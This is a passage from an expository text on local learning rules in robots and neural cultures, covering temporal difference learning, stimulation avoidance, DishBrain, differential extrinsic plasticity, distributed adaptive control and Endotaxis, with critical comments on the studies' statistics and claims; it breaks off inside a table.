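Here r is the reward, v is the unit's output, used to predict future reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The input u lingers, as in the differential Hebbian rule.

Suppose a light comes on at step 1 and food worth 1 arrives at step 3. Each step from the light onward has its own weight, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. On the first trial the unit's prediction is 0 throughout, so the only error is 1, when the food arrives, and the weight for step 2 rises to 0.5. On the second trial the prediction rises from 0 at step 1 to 0.5 at step 2. This produces an error of 0.5 before the food arrives, which raises the weight for step 1 to 0.25. After many trials both weights are close to 1, and the error occurs when the light comes on rather than when the food arrives.

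Kolodziejski and colleagues show that the temporal difference rule is close to the collision robot's rule. With γ near 1, the difference between successive outputs is roughly the output's rate of change v′, so the rule becomes μ × (r + v′) × u. Without r, it is the differential Hebbian rule. The two rules differ in how the important event enters the circuit. Food changes the weights of a temporal difference unit but doesn't drive its output. The bump drove the robot's output, which controlled its wheels and also changed the weights.

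A temporal difference unit whose weights start at zero has no output at first, so it can't produce any action. Designers usually add a second network, the actor, to select actions, while the first, the critic, only evaluates how well things are going. Temporal difference learning settles when the error averages zero, which can happen while food keeps arriving, whereas the differential Hebbian rule settles when the reflex input stops. The first condition seems natural for something an animal keeps eating, and the second for something it can escape. Kolodziejski and colleagues compared the rules only in an open loop, so their results don't show which would steer a robot better.

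The critic's output represents how much reward is expected, but not which reward. If food and water are worth the same, the output is the same for both, so this kind of critic doesn't represent the outcome itself.

### When the right output ends a stimulus

*Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2016) uses no reward signal or score. Its simulated neurons communicate by brief pulses called spikes. As in real nerve cells, a connection strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when it fires just after. In this model, the two spikes must fall within about 20 milliseconds of each other. A gap of 5 milliseconds changes the connection's strength, or weight, by about 0.08, and the maximum weight is 10.

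Suppose an experimenter stimulates an input neuron continuously, so that it keeps firing, and an output neuron fires now and then because of background noise. The input neuron fires both shortly before and shortly after each output spike, so strengthening and weakening at least partly offset each other. If an output spike switches the stimulation off, the input spikes before it still strengthen the connection, but none follow to weaken it. The connection gets stronger, and next time the stimulation is likely to make the output neuron fire sooner. If an output spike switches the stimulation on instead, the input spikes come after it and the connection weakens.

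No connection receives a message that the stimulation has stopped. Stopping matters only because it prevents the spikes that would have undone the change. The rule is strictly local, and the evaluation comes entirely from how the environment responds to the output.

Sinapayen and colleagues tested this in networks of 100 neurons, 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory. The stimulation stopped when at least four of ten neurons in zone A fired and fewer than four did in zone B. Of 20 networks, 18 learned to produce this pattern quickly, and none did so without stimulation. Both zones ended up firing equally often, but at different moments. From the reaction times alone, one would think that these networks had learned to activate A and keep B quiet.

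They then connected such a network to a simulated round robot that drove at constant speed in a square arena 1,000 pixels wide. The robot had two distance sensors, pointing 45 degrees left and right of straight ahead. Each sensor stimulated ten input neurons when it detected a wall less than 80 pixels away. Each spike in one group of ten output neurons turned the robot 30 degrees left, and each spike in another group turned it 30 degrees right. Turning away from a wall therefore ended the stimulation. For an open-loop comparison, the input neurons received constant stimulation whatever the robot did.

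Over 20 runs in each condition, the closed-loop robots ended up spending 43 percent of their time within 80 pixels of a wall, and the open-loop robots 64 percent. The constant stimulation made the open-loop robots turn at random so often that they frequently left the walls by accident. When Sinapayen and colleagues reduced this stimulation to the average amount the closed-loop robots received, the open-loop robots spent more than 80 percent of their time near walls. This is good evidence that the timing of the stimulation mattered, not just the amount.

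The result is still modest. A robot that spread its time evenly over the floor would be that close to a wall between a fifth and a third of the time. Sinapayen and colleagues think corners are partly responsible, because turning away from one wall can bring the robot close to another, so the same output can either end the stimulation or start it.

The stimulation in this network only makes neurons fire, although the word "avoidance" suggests that it is unpleasant. If the builders had wired the sensors to be active in the open and silent near walls, the same rule would probably have trained the robot to move toward walls.

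### Cultured neurons

Sinapayen's group developed this idea to explain a 2001 experiment by Shahaf and Marom on cultures of 10,000 to 50,000 rat cortical neurons growing on electrodes. According to *Neural Autopoiesis* (Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues, 2020), Shahaf and Marom delivered one or two pulses a second to one site and stopped as soon as neurons at another chosen site responded 40 to 60 milliseconds after a pulse. With repetition, all the cultures learned to produce this response reliably, but only half succeeded when another site also had to stay quiet.

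Marom and Shahaf proposed that stimulation keeps rearranging the connections and that stopping it leaves the latest arrangement in place. Sinapayen and colleagues object that the next round of stimulation should then destroy the successful arrangement, and that if it didn't, one success should be enough. Their own account explains why improvement is gradual, but its timing is a problem. They stimulated their simulated neurons 1,000 times a second. In the cultures, the next pulse would have come at least half a second after the previous one, far outside a 20-millisecond window, so cancelling it would not directly prevent any weakening. Activity circulating through the culture might bridge the gap, but the simulations don't show that it does.

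Masumori and colleagues used much smaller cultures, of 47 to 110 rat neurons, to control robots. In the first experiment, a few input neurons received pulses when a virtual robot approached a wall. If more than five of ten output neurons fired in a set time window, the robot turned around and the pulses stopped. The experimenters chose output neurons that at first rarely responded to the pulses. Over six experiments on three cultures, the time from the first pulse to the turn fell quickly and stayed low. It did not fall and stay low when the pulses stopped at random.

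The second experiment used a real robot 5 centimetres across in an arena 60 centimetres square. Two input neurons received more frequent pulses as the robot got closer to a wall, and 20 output neurons slowed the wheels. A run counted as successful if the average time from the start of stimulation to avoiding the wall fell by at least 30 percent between the first and last ten minutes. Two of the five runs, again on three cultures, succeeded. The experimenters report no open-loop runs with this robot, so it isn't clear how often the time would fall that much by chance.

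In the three failures, the input neurons responded to the pulses as before, but the rest of the culture responded less and less. Masumori and colleagues report a p-value of 0.023 for this decline, from a signed-rank test with n = 3. With only three pairs, the test can't produce a p-value below 0.125, so the calculation must have used a different count. The decline is more credible because it also appeared in the first experiment when the pulses stopped at random.

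They write that the cultures "tried to learn" to avoid the stimulation and, when this failed, tended "to ignore" it, which sounds like an attempt followed by giving up. Their simulations reproduce both outcomes with a single rule in which weakening is slightly stronger than strengthening and acts over a longer window. Multiplying strength by window length gives 1.1 × 24 = 26.4 for weakening and 1.0 × 20 = 20 for strengthening. When input and output spikes are unrelated in time, weakening outweighs strengthening and the network gradually cuts off the input. When an output ends the stimulation, much of the weakening never happens and the connection grows. The network can therefore start ignoring the stimulation without detecting that it has failed to avoid it. When they made weakening much stronger, connections faded whether or not the stimulation was controllable, and the network learned nothing.

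Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest form of this mechanism needs more than about 20 pulses a second, whereas the cultures received about one a second. The simulations therefore offer a possible but undemonstrated explanation of the living cultures' behavior.

Learning is still hard to obtain in cultures. Lobov, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial computing in structured spiking neural networks with a robotic embodiment*, suspect that one reason is the cultures' uniform structure. In their simulations, strengthening a useful connection was easy, and the main problem was weakening the irrelevant ones. They divided a simulated network into competing modules and used it to control a LEGO robot with touch sensors and sonars. Like the collision robot, the LEGO robot began with a touch reflex and learned to respond to its sonars. The better the network separated useful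 from irrelevant connections, the fewer collisions the robot had in a ten-minute test.

### DishBrain and Pong

The best-known experiment of this kind is DishBrain, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022). It connected cultures of roughly a million mouse or human cortical cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture according to the ball's position. Activity in one set of "motor" regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. If the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same regular burst, 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and then the ball set off again in a random direction.

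The idea came from the free energy principle, the theory that neural systems act to make their inputs less surprising. The principle implied that a culture should come to favour whatever activity was followed by predictable input.

Kagan and colleagues compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first 5 minutes of each session with the average in the next 15. They had 101 sessions with 9 mouse cultures and 138 with 11 human ones. The three controls were electrode arrays with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved, and in the later period they did better than all the controls.

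The reported statistics are t = 6.15 for mouse cells and t = 10.44 for human cells. If the tests paired the two parts of each session, dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives a standardised effect size. On that assumption, the average improvement was about 0.6 of a standard deviation for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells, which is moderate to large. These figures measure how consistent the improvement was across sessions, not how many more balls the paddle hit.

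There are three reasons for caution. The human cultures began significantly below the empty arrays and the noise-driven paddle, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a poor start. In the later period, they had more long rallies than the noise-driven paddle, but not significantly more than the other two controls. Finally, the p-values are based on sessions rather than cultures. A t of 10.44 from 11 independent cultures would give a p-value of about one in a million, whereas the reported value is below one in a million billion. Sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest.

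In a second study, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback after a miss over 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual stimulation, others had a silent pause before the ball restarted, and for a third group the ball simply bounced on. Only the first group improved significantly within sessions, but the silent group did better than the third. Avoidance of stimulation alone doesn't easily explain this, because if silence strengthened whatever preceded it, a silent pause after each miss should have trained the cultures to miss.

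The experiment lacked the kind of control that Sinapayen's group used for their robot, which here would mean delivering the same hit-and-miss feedback regardless of what the paddle did. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed between their conditions, and they list decoupled stimulation as future work. Without that control, we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the link between the paddle and the feedback, and how much from the effect of this pattern of stimulation on the cells. I expect the link matters, given the results with other closed loops.

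They explain the result by saying that the culture "learns to avoid uncertainty". They also suggest a more ordinary mechanism, in which the regular burst after a hit stabilises the connections that were just active and the irregular stimulation after a miss disrupts them. This would be selection by consequences, much as in the board agent, and would not require the culture to register uncertainty as such. In recordings, the two motor regions were active separately more often during play than at rest. Moving the paddle requires such separate activity, but the finding fits both explanations. The learning did not reliably last from one session to the next.

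### The word "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues use "sentience" in their title and define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many readers will take the word to mean a capacity to feel, for which the experiment provides no evidence. Balci and colleagues published a critique in 2023. Yaron, Zhang and colleagues cite it in *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025) when they note that questions remain about the intelligence or sentience of such behaviour.

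The defence of "sentient" depends on its definition. If the word only means responsive in an adaptive way, the claim is about behaviour, and the experiment supports it to the extent that the cultures learned. But that definition arguably also covers the two-wheeled collision robot, whose forty weights adapted its responses to its sensors, and few people would call that robot sentient. A technical definition also tends to get lost when the word already has moral weight. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of DishBrain, has "Silicon Sentience" in its subtitle. "Adaptive" would have described the finding with much less risk of misunderstanding.

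The term "goal-directed" raises a similar problem. Kagan and colleagues usefully qualify it in their conclusion, which refers to "externally defined goal-directed behavior". The experimenters chose what counted as success in each of these systems, even those with no reward signal.

| System | Inputs and outputs the experimenters chose | What they counted as success | What selected the behaviour |
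|---|---|---|---|
| Board agent | Record of nearby obstacles; four moves | Reaching the top row in few steps | Score at the end, penalty at obstacles |
| Simulated wall-avoiding robot | Two distance sensors; two steering groups | Time spent away from walls | End of stimulation |
| Shahaf and Marom's cultures | One stimulated site; one response site | A response 40 to 60 milliseconds after a pulse | End of stimulation |
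| Masumori's small robot | Two input neurons; 20 output neurons | Turning away from walls sooner | Fewer pulses |
| DishBrain | Eight electrodes for the ball; fixed motor regions | Paddle meets ball | Regular burst after a hit, irregular stimulation after a miss |

Shahaf and Marom could pick almost any response site. If they had picked a different one, an observer would have thought the same culture had a different aim.

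### From flat cultures to organoids

Attempts to give cultured neurons a body predate DishBrain. Yaron and colleagues trace the idea to 1997, when Potter and colleagues proposed letting a culture control a simulated animal. In 2008, Bakkum and colleagues trained cultured networks to steer a simulated animal towards chosen areas, using patterned stimulation to change the network and random background stimulation to keep it stable. Tessadori and colleagues (2012) had hippocampal neurons steer a virtual robot around obstacles and reinforced successful movements with rapid bursts of stimulation. The cultures performed better when the neurons grew in separate compartments, which fits Lobov's suspicion about uniform networks.

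In some systems, much of the learning happens outside the cells. Yada and colleagues (2021) used a culture of neurons to guide a robot through a maze, but a computer algorithm learned to convert the culture's spikes into a usable signal. The robot's success therefore can't be credited to changes in the culture alone.

Later work on DishBrain compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which large artificial networks learn from reward. According to Yaron and colleagues, the neurons learned faster than the artificial networks when training data were limited. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* describes the cultures' activity as consistent with "an innate ability to learn". Cells may well have such an ability, but what they learn here still depends on the feedback the experimenters attach to the paddle.

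Researchers have also used brain organoids, which are three-dimensional clusters of neural tissue grown from stem cells. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* reports goal-directed learning by cortical organoids in Cartpole, a standard task in which the controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The organoids worked in a closed loop, which this kind of learning requires.

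Other organoid studies are easy to mistake for evidence of learning. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes a four-legged robot linked to a brain organoid. When the robot's sensor detects an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, the system shines a predefined pattern of light on the organoid. The researchers connect the organoid's activity to the robot's movements. The robot could avoid obstacles without any learning, as long as the light reliably makes the organoid fire and the software turns that firing into a change of course. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, researchers stimulated organoids with signals derived from Braille letters and decoded the responses, which did not affect the signals the organoids received next. The researchers describe the work as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of learning.

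## Purposeful-looking movement without a reward or a task

The collision robot had a reflex, the board agent had a score, and the cultured neurons received stimulation that depended on what they did. *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (Der and Martius, 2015) describes a rule, differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), that has no reward, no task, no wired-in reaction to obstacles and no such stimulation. Simulated robots that use it still come to crawl, walk and turn wheels.

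DEP's forerunner was homeokinesis, which *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015) summarises as a balance between dynamical instability and predictability. A robot that stands still is perfectly predictable, while one that overreacts to every sensor reading thrashes about. Homeokinesis adjusts the connections so that small sensor changes have large effects, provided that a simple internal model can still predict them. *From Motor Babbling to Purposive Actions* (Der and Martius, 2006) said that this approach produced "purposive actions" in simulated wheeled and spherical robots. By 2015, Der and Martius were more careful and called the behaviour "seemingly purposeful". They also considered their earlier rules biologically implausible, because they required the network to invert matrices.

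### Learning from what the joints did

The DEP controller has a single layer of connections from joint-angle sensors to motors. Each motor unit adds up its weighted inputs and sends its joint a target angle:

y = tanh(C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + … + h)

The x's are the measured angles, the C's are the weights, and h is an adjustable threshold. The tanh function keeps the target between −1 and 1. The motors give way under load, so the floor or a push can keep a joint from reaching its target. The sensors measure the angle the joint reaches.

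The usual differential Hebbian rule multiplies changes in the sensors by changes in the motor commands. If the commands are constant, the product is zero and the robot learns nothing. Der and Martius therefore replaced the actual motor change with one that an inverse model, the matrix M, reconstructs from what the sensors register a moment later:

reconstructed motor change = M × later sensor change

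τ × dC/dt = (reconstructed motor change × earlier sensor change) − C

In the humanoid, M pairs each sensor with the motor of the same joint. If the target angle of the elbow changes by 0.10 but the floor stops the elbow after 0.04, the reconstructed change is 0.04. If someone pushes a resting arm and the elbow moves by 0.05, the reconstructed change is 0.05, although the motor command didn't change. The word "extrinsic" refers to such outside effects.

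With this one-to-one model, the connection from the hip sensor to the knee motor grows if the knee tends to move just after the hip. Der and Martius call this "chaining together what changes together". For example, swinging the hip may throw the lower leg forward through mechanics alone. The rule then strengthens the connection, so the knee motor adds to the movement on the next swing.

The term −C makes the weights fade over a time set by τ, so they are a running average of recent movement. If τ is 4 seconds, then 12 seconds after the robot starts moving differently, the old movement accounts for only about 5 percent of the average.

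Der and Martius describe DEP as local, which is true only in a broad sense. It doesn't meet the strict definition of Khacef and colleagues, because the later sensor change has to reach the motor unit by an extra route. Der and Martius suggest that a separate synapse could deliver it.

### How a small disturbance becomes a rhythm

All weights start at zero, so the motors hold every joint at its central position. Once a disturbance has made the weights slightly different from zero, the controller scales them up:

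C ← κ × C ÷ (length of C + ρ)

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and ρ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gain κ sets the strength of the feedback. Der and Martius scale either all the weights together or each motor's weights separately. Scaling them separately keeps every motor active.

Suppose a single joint always reaches its target within one time step, and its weight is positive and therefore equal to κ. If κ is 0.8, a displacement of 0.01 shrinks to 0.001 in ten steps. If κ is 1.4, it grows to 0.27 in ten steps and levels off at about 0.8, where tanh flattens out. The joint would stay there. In the crawling experiment, a second adjustment prevented this by lowering h while the motor command was positive and raising it while the command was negative, which pushed the joint back.

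Two joints can keep up a rhythm without that adjustment. Suppose they swing back and forth a quarter of a cycle apart and advance by 30 degrees of the cycle at each step. Averaging the products of successive movements over a full cycle, and scaling the weights for each motor to a length of 1, gives:

| | From sensor 1 | From sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To motor 1 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| To motor 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

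When a swing is so small that tanh makes almost no difference, these weights move the joints from 0.10 and 0 to 0.087 and 0.050, the next position in the same cycle. The movement therefore produces the weights that keep it going. Der and Martius prove this only for idealised oscillations, but they often found similar weight patterns in their robots.

The controller uses no random numbers. The rhythm that develops depends on the first disturbance, on κ and τ, and on the robot's body and surroundings. Der and Martius describe such behaviour as "broken symmetry". When the robot is at rest with all weights at zero, the rule favours neither left over right nor forwards over backwards. Similarly, a pencil balanced on its tip has no preferred direction, but a slight draught can determine which way it falls.

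### A humanoid that crawls forwards

The simulated humanoid had 18 motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, giving 324 weights. Der and Martius released it upright, slightly above the ground. It landed on its feet, fell onto its arms and ended up face down. The impact moved its joints, which gave the rule its first signal. Small movements grew, the hips began to sway, and after a long series of other patterns the robot crawled forwards. In their video, the crawl is stable from about four and a half minutes in.

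Random trial and error would have had little chance of finding this. Der and Martius calculate that with only five possible commands per motor and 50 time steps a second, there are 5⁹⁰⁰ possible command sequences for one second, a number with 630 digits. DEP avoids most of them because it amplifies only movements the body has already begun.

They write that an external observer would think the robot was following a purpose and exploring its environment. They attribute the forward direction to the shape of the body, because the lower legs hinder backward movement when the robot is on its hands and knees. When they made the arms weaker, a lower crawl developed.

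The six-legged robot is a useful comparison because its front and back are almost the same. With the same rule and no further guidance, it usually swayed or jumped on the spot. This is what we would expect if the humanoid's direction came from its body, but the two robots differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test.

In other robots, the body coordinates movement even without learning. *Neural self-organization for muscle-driven robots* (2023) describes a simulated six-legged robot with 24 muscles and fixed connection strengths. Opposing muscles had separate, unconnected controllers, yet they came to pull alternately because they moved the same limb. *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (Sándor, Jahn and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated barrel-shaped robot with a single neuron. For some settings, its motor became active only if the barrel was already rolling.

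### Six legs and a hand-set model

Der and Martius gave the six-legged robot more than the basic rule to get it to walk. The robot had 18 motorised joints and 18 angle sensors. They added copies of 12 sensor signals, delayed by 0.2 seconds, and set the inverse model by hand. One set of entries in the model linked each leg's forward-and-back movement to its up-and-down movement, so that the foot would tend to move in a circle. Four negative entries made neighbouring legs on the same side tend to swing in opposite directions.

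Within a few seconds the robot was walking with its left and right legs in step, each pair touching down in turn. It then switched to a gait in which the front and hind pairs moved together. After its front legs got stuck, it switched to the tripod gait common in insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

In a second run, Der and Martius set the model so that opposite legs would alternate and neighbouring legs would follow one another with a fixed delay. The tripod gait came first, and two more gaits appeared when they shortened the sensor delay. Of the four transitions in the two runs, one was spontaneous, one followed an accident, and two followed a change the experimenters made.

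IST Austria, where Martius worked, gave the public a simpler account. Its *How sensorimotor intelligence may develop* (2015) states that the robots were "not given any form of instruction or task" and credits them with a "simple, learned self-model". Der and Martius explain how a robot could learn its inverse model by making slow trial movements beforehand, but they made the walking robot's model themselves. It contained no complete gait, and several gaits emerged from the same few entries. The entries did specify which legs should alternate, which is a large part of what makes a movement a walk.

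They also compared DEP with ordinary differential Hebbian learning on this robot. With the ordinary rule, the robot couldn't leave the starting state, so after ten seconds they copied in the weights that DEP had produced, but it still failed to keep moving. A strong push at 45 seconds changed the robot's movement under DEP but had little effect under the ordinary rule. They report one run with each rule.

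### Wheels, bottles and brushes

In another simulation, Der and Martius sat the humanoid on a stool and attached its hands to the cranks of a heavy wheel. After some irregular movement, it turned the wheel steadily. The wheel had to be heavy because a light one would not push back enough to affect the joint sensors. When Der and Martius attached one robot to each crank, the two robots synchronized through the forces they exerted on each other. Der and Martius call this "emerging cooperation", although neither robot had any information about its partner beyond those forces. A robot fixed to a crank can also make few regular movements other than turning it.

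Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, used a physical robot arm with tendons and springs. They used nine of its artificial muscles and measured the length and tension of each tendon. They again added delayed copies of the sensor signals, which favour rhythmic movement. When they hung a weight from the arm on a string, its slight tugs on the springs grew within about half a minute into a steady circular swing. Shortening the string ended the swing immediately. With a half-filled bottle attached, the arm shook it more or less lengthwise, whether the bottle was horizontal or vertical. With a brush and a table in reach, the arm usually ended up wiping the table, because the surface damped any movement towards it.

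Der and Martius write that the robot "may be said to recognize the object's identity", meaning that each object leads to its own pattern of movement. In that sense, a spring balance also recognises objects, because it stretches by different amounts under different weights. The robot's pattern of movement also depends heavily on the whole set-up. *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (Der and Martius, 2016) reports that the post supporting the arm swayed along with the shaking, and that the shaking stopped at once when someone held the post still.

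People who handled the arm had a strong impression that it was acting intentionally. When a user tried to move it rhythmically, it resisted at first and seemed to have "a will of its own", then followed, and finally kept up the movement by itself. The running average probably explains this change. At first the weights still reflect the arm's earlier movement, and after a few seconds they reflect the user's.

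### Whether plasticity can replace curiosity and motivation

Der and Martius argue from their 2015 experiments that curiosity, motivation and creativity can be grounded in synaptic plasticity, without any higher-level construct. In the 2017 paper they suggest that we may even question the status of such concepts in humans. Martius, Hostettler and colleagues argue in *Self-organized control of an tendon driven arm by differential extrinsic plasticity* that turning a wheel can count as a "cognitive act", but only if we define cognition by the interaction of agent and environment rather than by computation and representation.

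The robots show that many kinds of coordinated movement can develop without a curiosity module. This is weak evidence about curiosity in animals, because different mechanisms can produce similar movement. Der and Martius acknowledge that it is an open question whether any nervous system uses their rule.

Curiosity normally involves some preference for the unfamiliar, and DEP has no measure of familiarity. It amplifies whatever regular movement is under way until a disturbance or a drift in the weights leads to another. Pinneri and Martius (2018), in *Systematic self-exploration of behaviors for robots in a dynamical systems framework*, report that a simulated six-legged robot learned to move around in 50 different ways in 30 minutes. But they had added what the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls a "repelling potential" to make the robot work through its possible movements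 systematically. If DEP alone amounted to curiosity, they should not have needed this addition.

The case for motivation is weaker still, because a motivated agent keeps pursuing an outcome when circumstances change. When the experimenters forced the wheel to turn the other way, the humanoid soon kept it turning in the new direction. When someone stopped the bottle-shaking arm and let go three seconds later, it began a different pattern. After someone guided the arm with the brush through a wiping movement by hand for 11 seconds, it continued the movement for only a few seconds before drifting away from it. Nothing in these circuits brings back an earlier outcome once another pattern has become stable. Like the uncontrolled heater, the crawling robot has at most an end state, which lasts only until something disturbs it.

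Experimenters can preserve a pattern by saving its weights and switching learning off. Der and Martius replayed all of the six-legged robot's gaits this way. But a person then decides which pattern to keep and when to use it.

DEP also favours movements that repeat. Der and Martius note that their arm can discover shaking and turning but will not discover that one can sit on a chair or lean against a wall. They set no task, but they built in what the 2016 paper calls a "generic drive" towards correlated joint movement, with enough gain to keep the robot active.

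### Adding a goal from outside

Birrell, Abdulali and Iida (2022), in *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control*, observe that DEP behaviours "appear to be goal-driven, but yet they are not". They tested whether a simplified version, without any feedback from the body, could move a simulated two-joint arm to a chosen point. A search program tried up to 4,096 sets of starting weights until one brought the tip of the arm within a centimetre of the target. It succeeded in all 100 trials, though one described example took 1,541 attempts. The search program stored the target and determined when to stop, while the DEP network only supplied paths, one of which happened to pass close enough to the target.

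Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022) divided the work in a similar way in *DEP-RL*, which used reinforcement learning to train simulated bodies with up to 120 muscles. Random muscle signals are a poor way to explore such a body because they largely cancel out. If 100 muscles share the work of one and receive independent random signals, their combined force is typically a tenth as large as the single muscle's would be. DEP makes muscles work together, so the body moves much more. During training, DEP alternated with a controller that was rewarded for, say, running fast or reaching a target, and the reward determined which movements the controller learned. The combination learned faster than the other methods they tested.

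DEP did not guarantee natural-looking movement. According to *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023), robots trained this way bent some joints too far and tensed opposing muscles against each other. Adding biologically motivated terms to the reward made their gait much more like human walking. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for controlling simulated muscles across the whole body, still includes DEP-RL as a specialised method for comparison. In DEP-RL, DEP generates the exploratory movements and a reward defines the task.

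## Local rules that build maps and routes to a target

The DEP robots kept no record of any outcome, so they had nothing to return to after a disturbance. Other networks that learn by local rules do keep such a record. Some store the moves that led to a target. Others learn which places are connected and hold the target in a separate state, so changing that state changes the route. The second kind has a goal representation, even though each of its connections learned locally. Usually, though, something outside the network chooses the target.

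### Storing a route when it succeeds

In 1992, Paul Verschure and colleagues introduced a robot controller called distributed adaptive control. *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots* (Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas, 2003) describes a version with three layers. The lowest layer has reflexes that turn the robot away after a collision and towards a target when it senses one. If neither reflex is active, the robot drives forward.

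The second layer connects a longer-range sensor, such as a camera, to "internal state" units, which respond to collisions or targets and trigger the reflexes. If s is the activity of an internal-state unit and u that of a camera unit, the rule is

weight change = μ × s × (u − p)

where p is the camera activity that the internal-state units predict, given their current weights. Suppose the robot hits a yellow wall. The collision unit and the yellow camera unit are both at 1 and the weight between them is 0, so p is 0 and the weight grows. As the weight approaches 1, so does the prediction, and growth stops. Yellow alone can then make the robot turn.

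With a single internal-state unit, this is essentially Oja's rule. With several, the change in each connection depends on what all of them jointly predict. *Distributed Adaptive Control* (Verschure, 1998) describes inhibitory connections that carry this prediction back to the camera units. *A bottom up approach towards the acquisition and expression of sequential representations* (Verschure and Voegtlin, 1999) calls the learning strictly local because each change depends only on the two cells at a connection. However, the equation assumes that the returning connections have the same strengths as the forward ones, so some mechanism has to keep them equal.

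The third layer is a memory, which switches on when the average prediction error falls below a fixed threshold. It holds the last 25 stimulus-action pairs in a short-term store. When the robot reaches a target, the controller copies these pairs into a long-term store with room for 64 sequences. From then on, the controller compares the current stimulus with all stored stimuli, and the best match determines the next action unless a reflex is active.

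The controller multiplies each pair's mismatch by a factor that is normally 1, and the pair with the lowest product wins. To keep the robot on one route, each win lowers the factor for the pair stored after the winner. Suppose the next pair on the current route has a mismatch of 0.30, and a pair from another route has 0.25. If the next pair's factor has dropped to 0.5, its product is 0.15. The other pair's factor is still 1, so its product is 0.25, and the robot stays on its route.

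In an early simulation that Verschure describes, a robot with this memory found 53 targets and had 73 collisions, while one without it found 34 targets and had 106 collisions. For the last 3,000 of the 10,000 time steps, the targets gave off no signal, so the robots could find them only by chance or from what they had learned.

### How behaviour alters perception through the environment

In 2003, Verschure and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated robots with the memory layer switched on and 1,000 with it off. They also used entropy to measure how varied the robots' positions and sensor inputs were. Entropy is higher when a robot spreads its time more evenly over the possible positions or inputs.

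| Measure | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of positions | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Entropy of sampled sensor inputs | 6.80 | 7.95 |
| Average weight change in the second layer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Average number of oscillations around the error threshold | 3.86 | 6.31 |

A robot that visited all positions equally often would have a position entropy of 15.4, and one that kept to the shortest loop between targets would have 11.2. If these entropies are in bits, the drop in position entropy from 15.1 to 14.2 is like going from 35,000 equally common positions to 19,000, and the drop in sensor-input entropy is like going from about 250 equally common inputs to 110.

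The last two rows are more surprising because the memory layer has no connections back to the second layer, so it must have influenced that layer through the robot's movements. When the robot follows stored routes, it encounters fewer different stimuli, which leaves the second layer with fewer inputs to learn. Its predictions improve and its weights change less. The lower error then keeps the memory layer switched on, which keeps the robot on its routes.

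To test whether this feedback improves performance, Verschure and colleagues froze the second layer's weights at the values they had when the robot stored its first sequence. Performance fell sharply. This shows that continued learning in the second layer helps, but not that it helps because the range of inputs is narrower. A better control would let the second layer keep learning, but from inputs recorded by a robot without memory.

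They repeated the comparison with a Khepera, a real robot 5.5 centimetres across, in an arena with a yellow wall and coloured patches on the floor. Lamps served as targets while the robot learned. With the memory off, it mostly followed the wall and found the target areas only by chance. With the memory on, it used the patches to reach the target areas reliably. The highest probability of moving from one particular patch to another rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

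The second robot's memory holds only stimuli and the actions that followed them. The target determined which sequences the robot saved, but no part of the memory represents the target. To send this robot to one lamp rather than another, an experimenter would have to replace or suppress sequences, since there is no target setting to change. Verschure and colleagues write that the robot "develops a habit" of following established paths. That description seems right, although it would be natural to say instead that the robot knew where the light was and wanted to get there.

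### A signal that gets stronger towards the water

In *Endotaxis*, Zhang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) propose a network that keeps the map separate from the target, to explain how mice behaved in a labyrinth with 63 three-way junctions. The mice learned where a resource was after finding it once, and on their first visit they could return to the entrance by a direct route they had never taken.

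Animals can follow a smell by trying several directions and choosing the one where it gets stronger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a brain could generate a "virtual odor" for a place that has no smell and follow it in the same way. In their network, each place has a point cell that is active when the animal is there. Each point cell drives one map cell, and the map cells connect to one another and to goal cells. Each goal cell also receives a signal from a sensor for one resource, such as water.

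All the learned connections start at zero. When the animal steps from one place to the next, the two map cells are active in quick succession and the connections between them jump to 1. The network can learn the whole map this way before the animal has found any reward. When the animal finds water, the connections from the map cells to the water cell change by

weight change = α × (F − r) × v

where α is the learning rate, F is the signal from the water sensor, r is the signal the goal cell already receives from the map, and v is the activity of the map cell. Learning stops when r equals F. Both rules use only signals available in the two neurons that a connection joins.

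### A five-place maze worked by hand

Suppose a maze has an entrance that leads to a junction. To the left is a dead end with cheese. To the right is a passage, and beyond it a dead end with water. The animal has walked along every corridor, so all neighbouring map cells have connections of strength 1. The activity of a map cell is

activity = γ × (input from its point cell + activities of the neighbouring map cells)

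The point cell's input is 1 if the animal is at that place and 0 otherwise. With a gain γ of 0.2, solving the five equations gives the following activities.

| Map cell | Animal at the water | Animal in the right passage | Animal at the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
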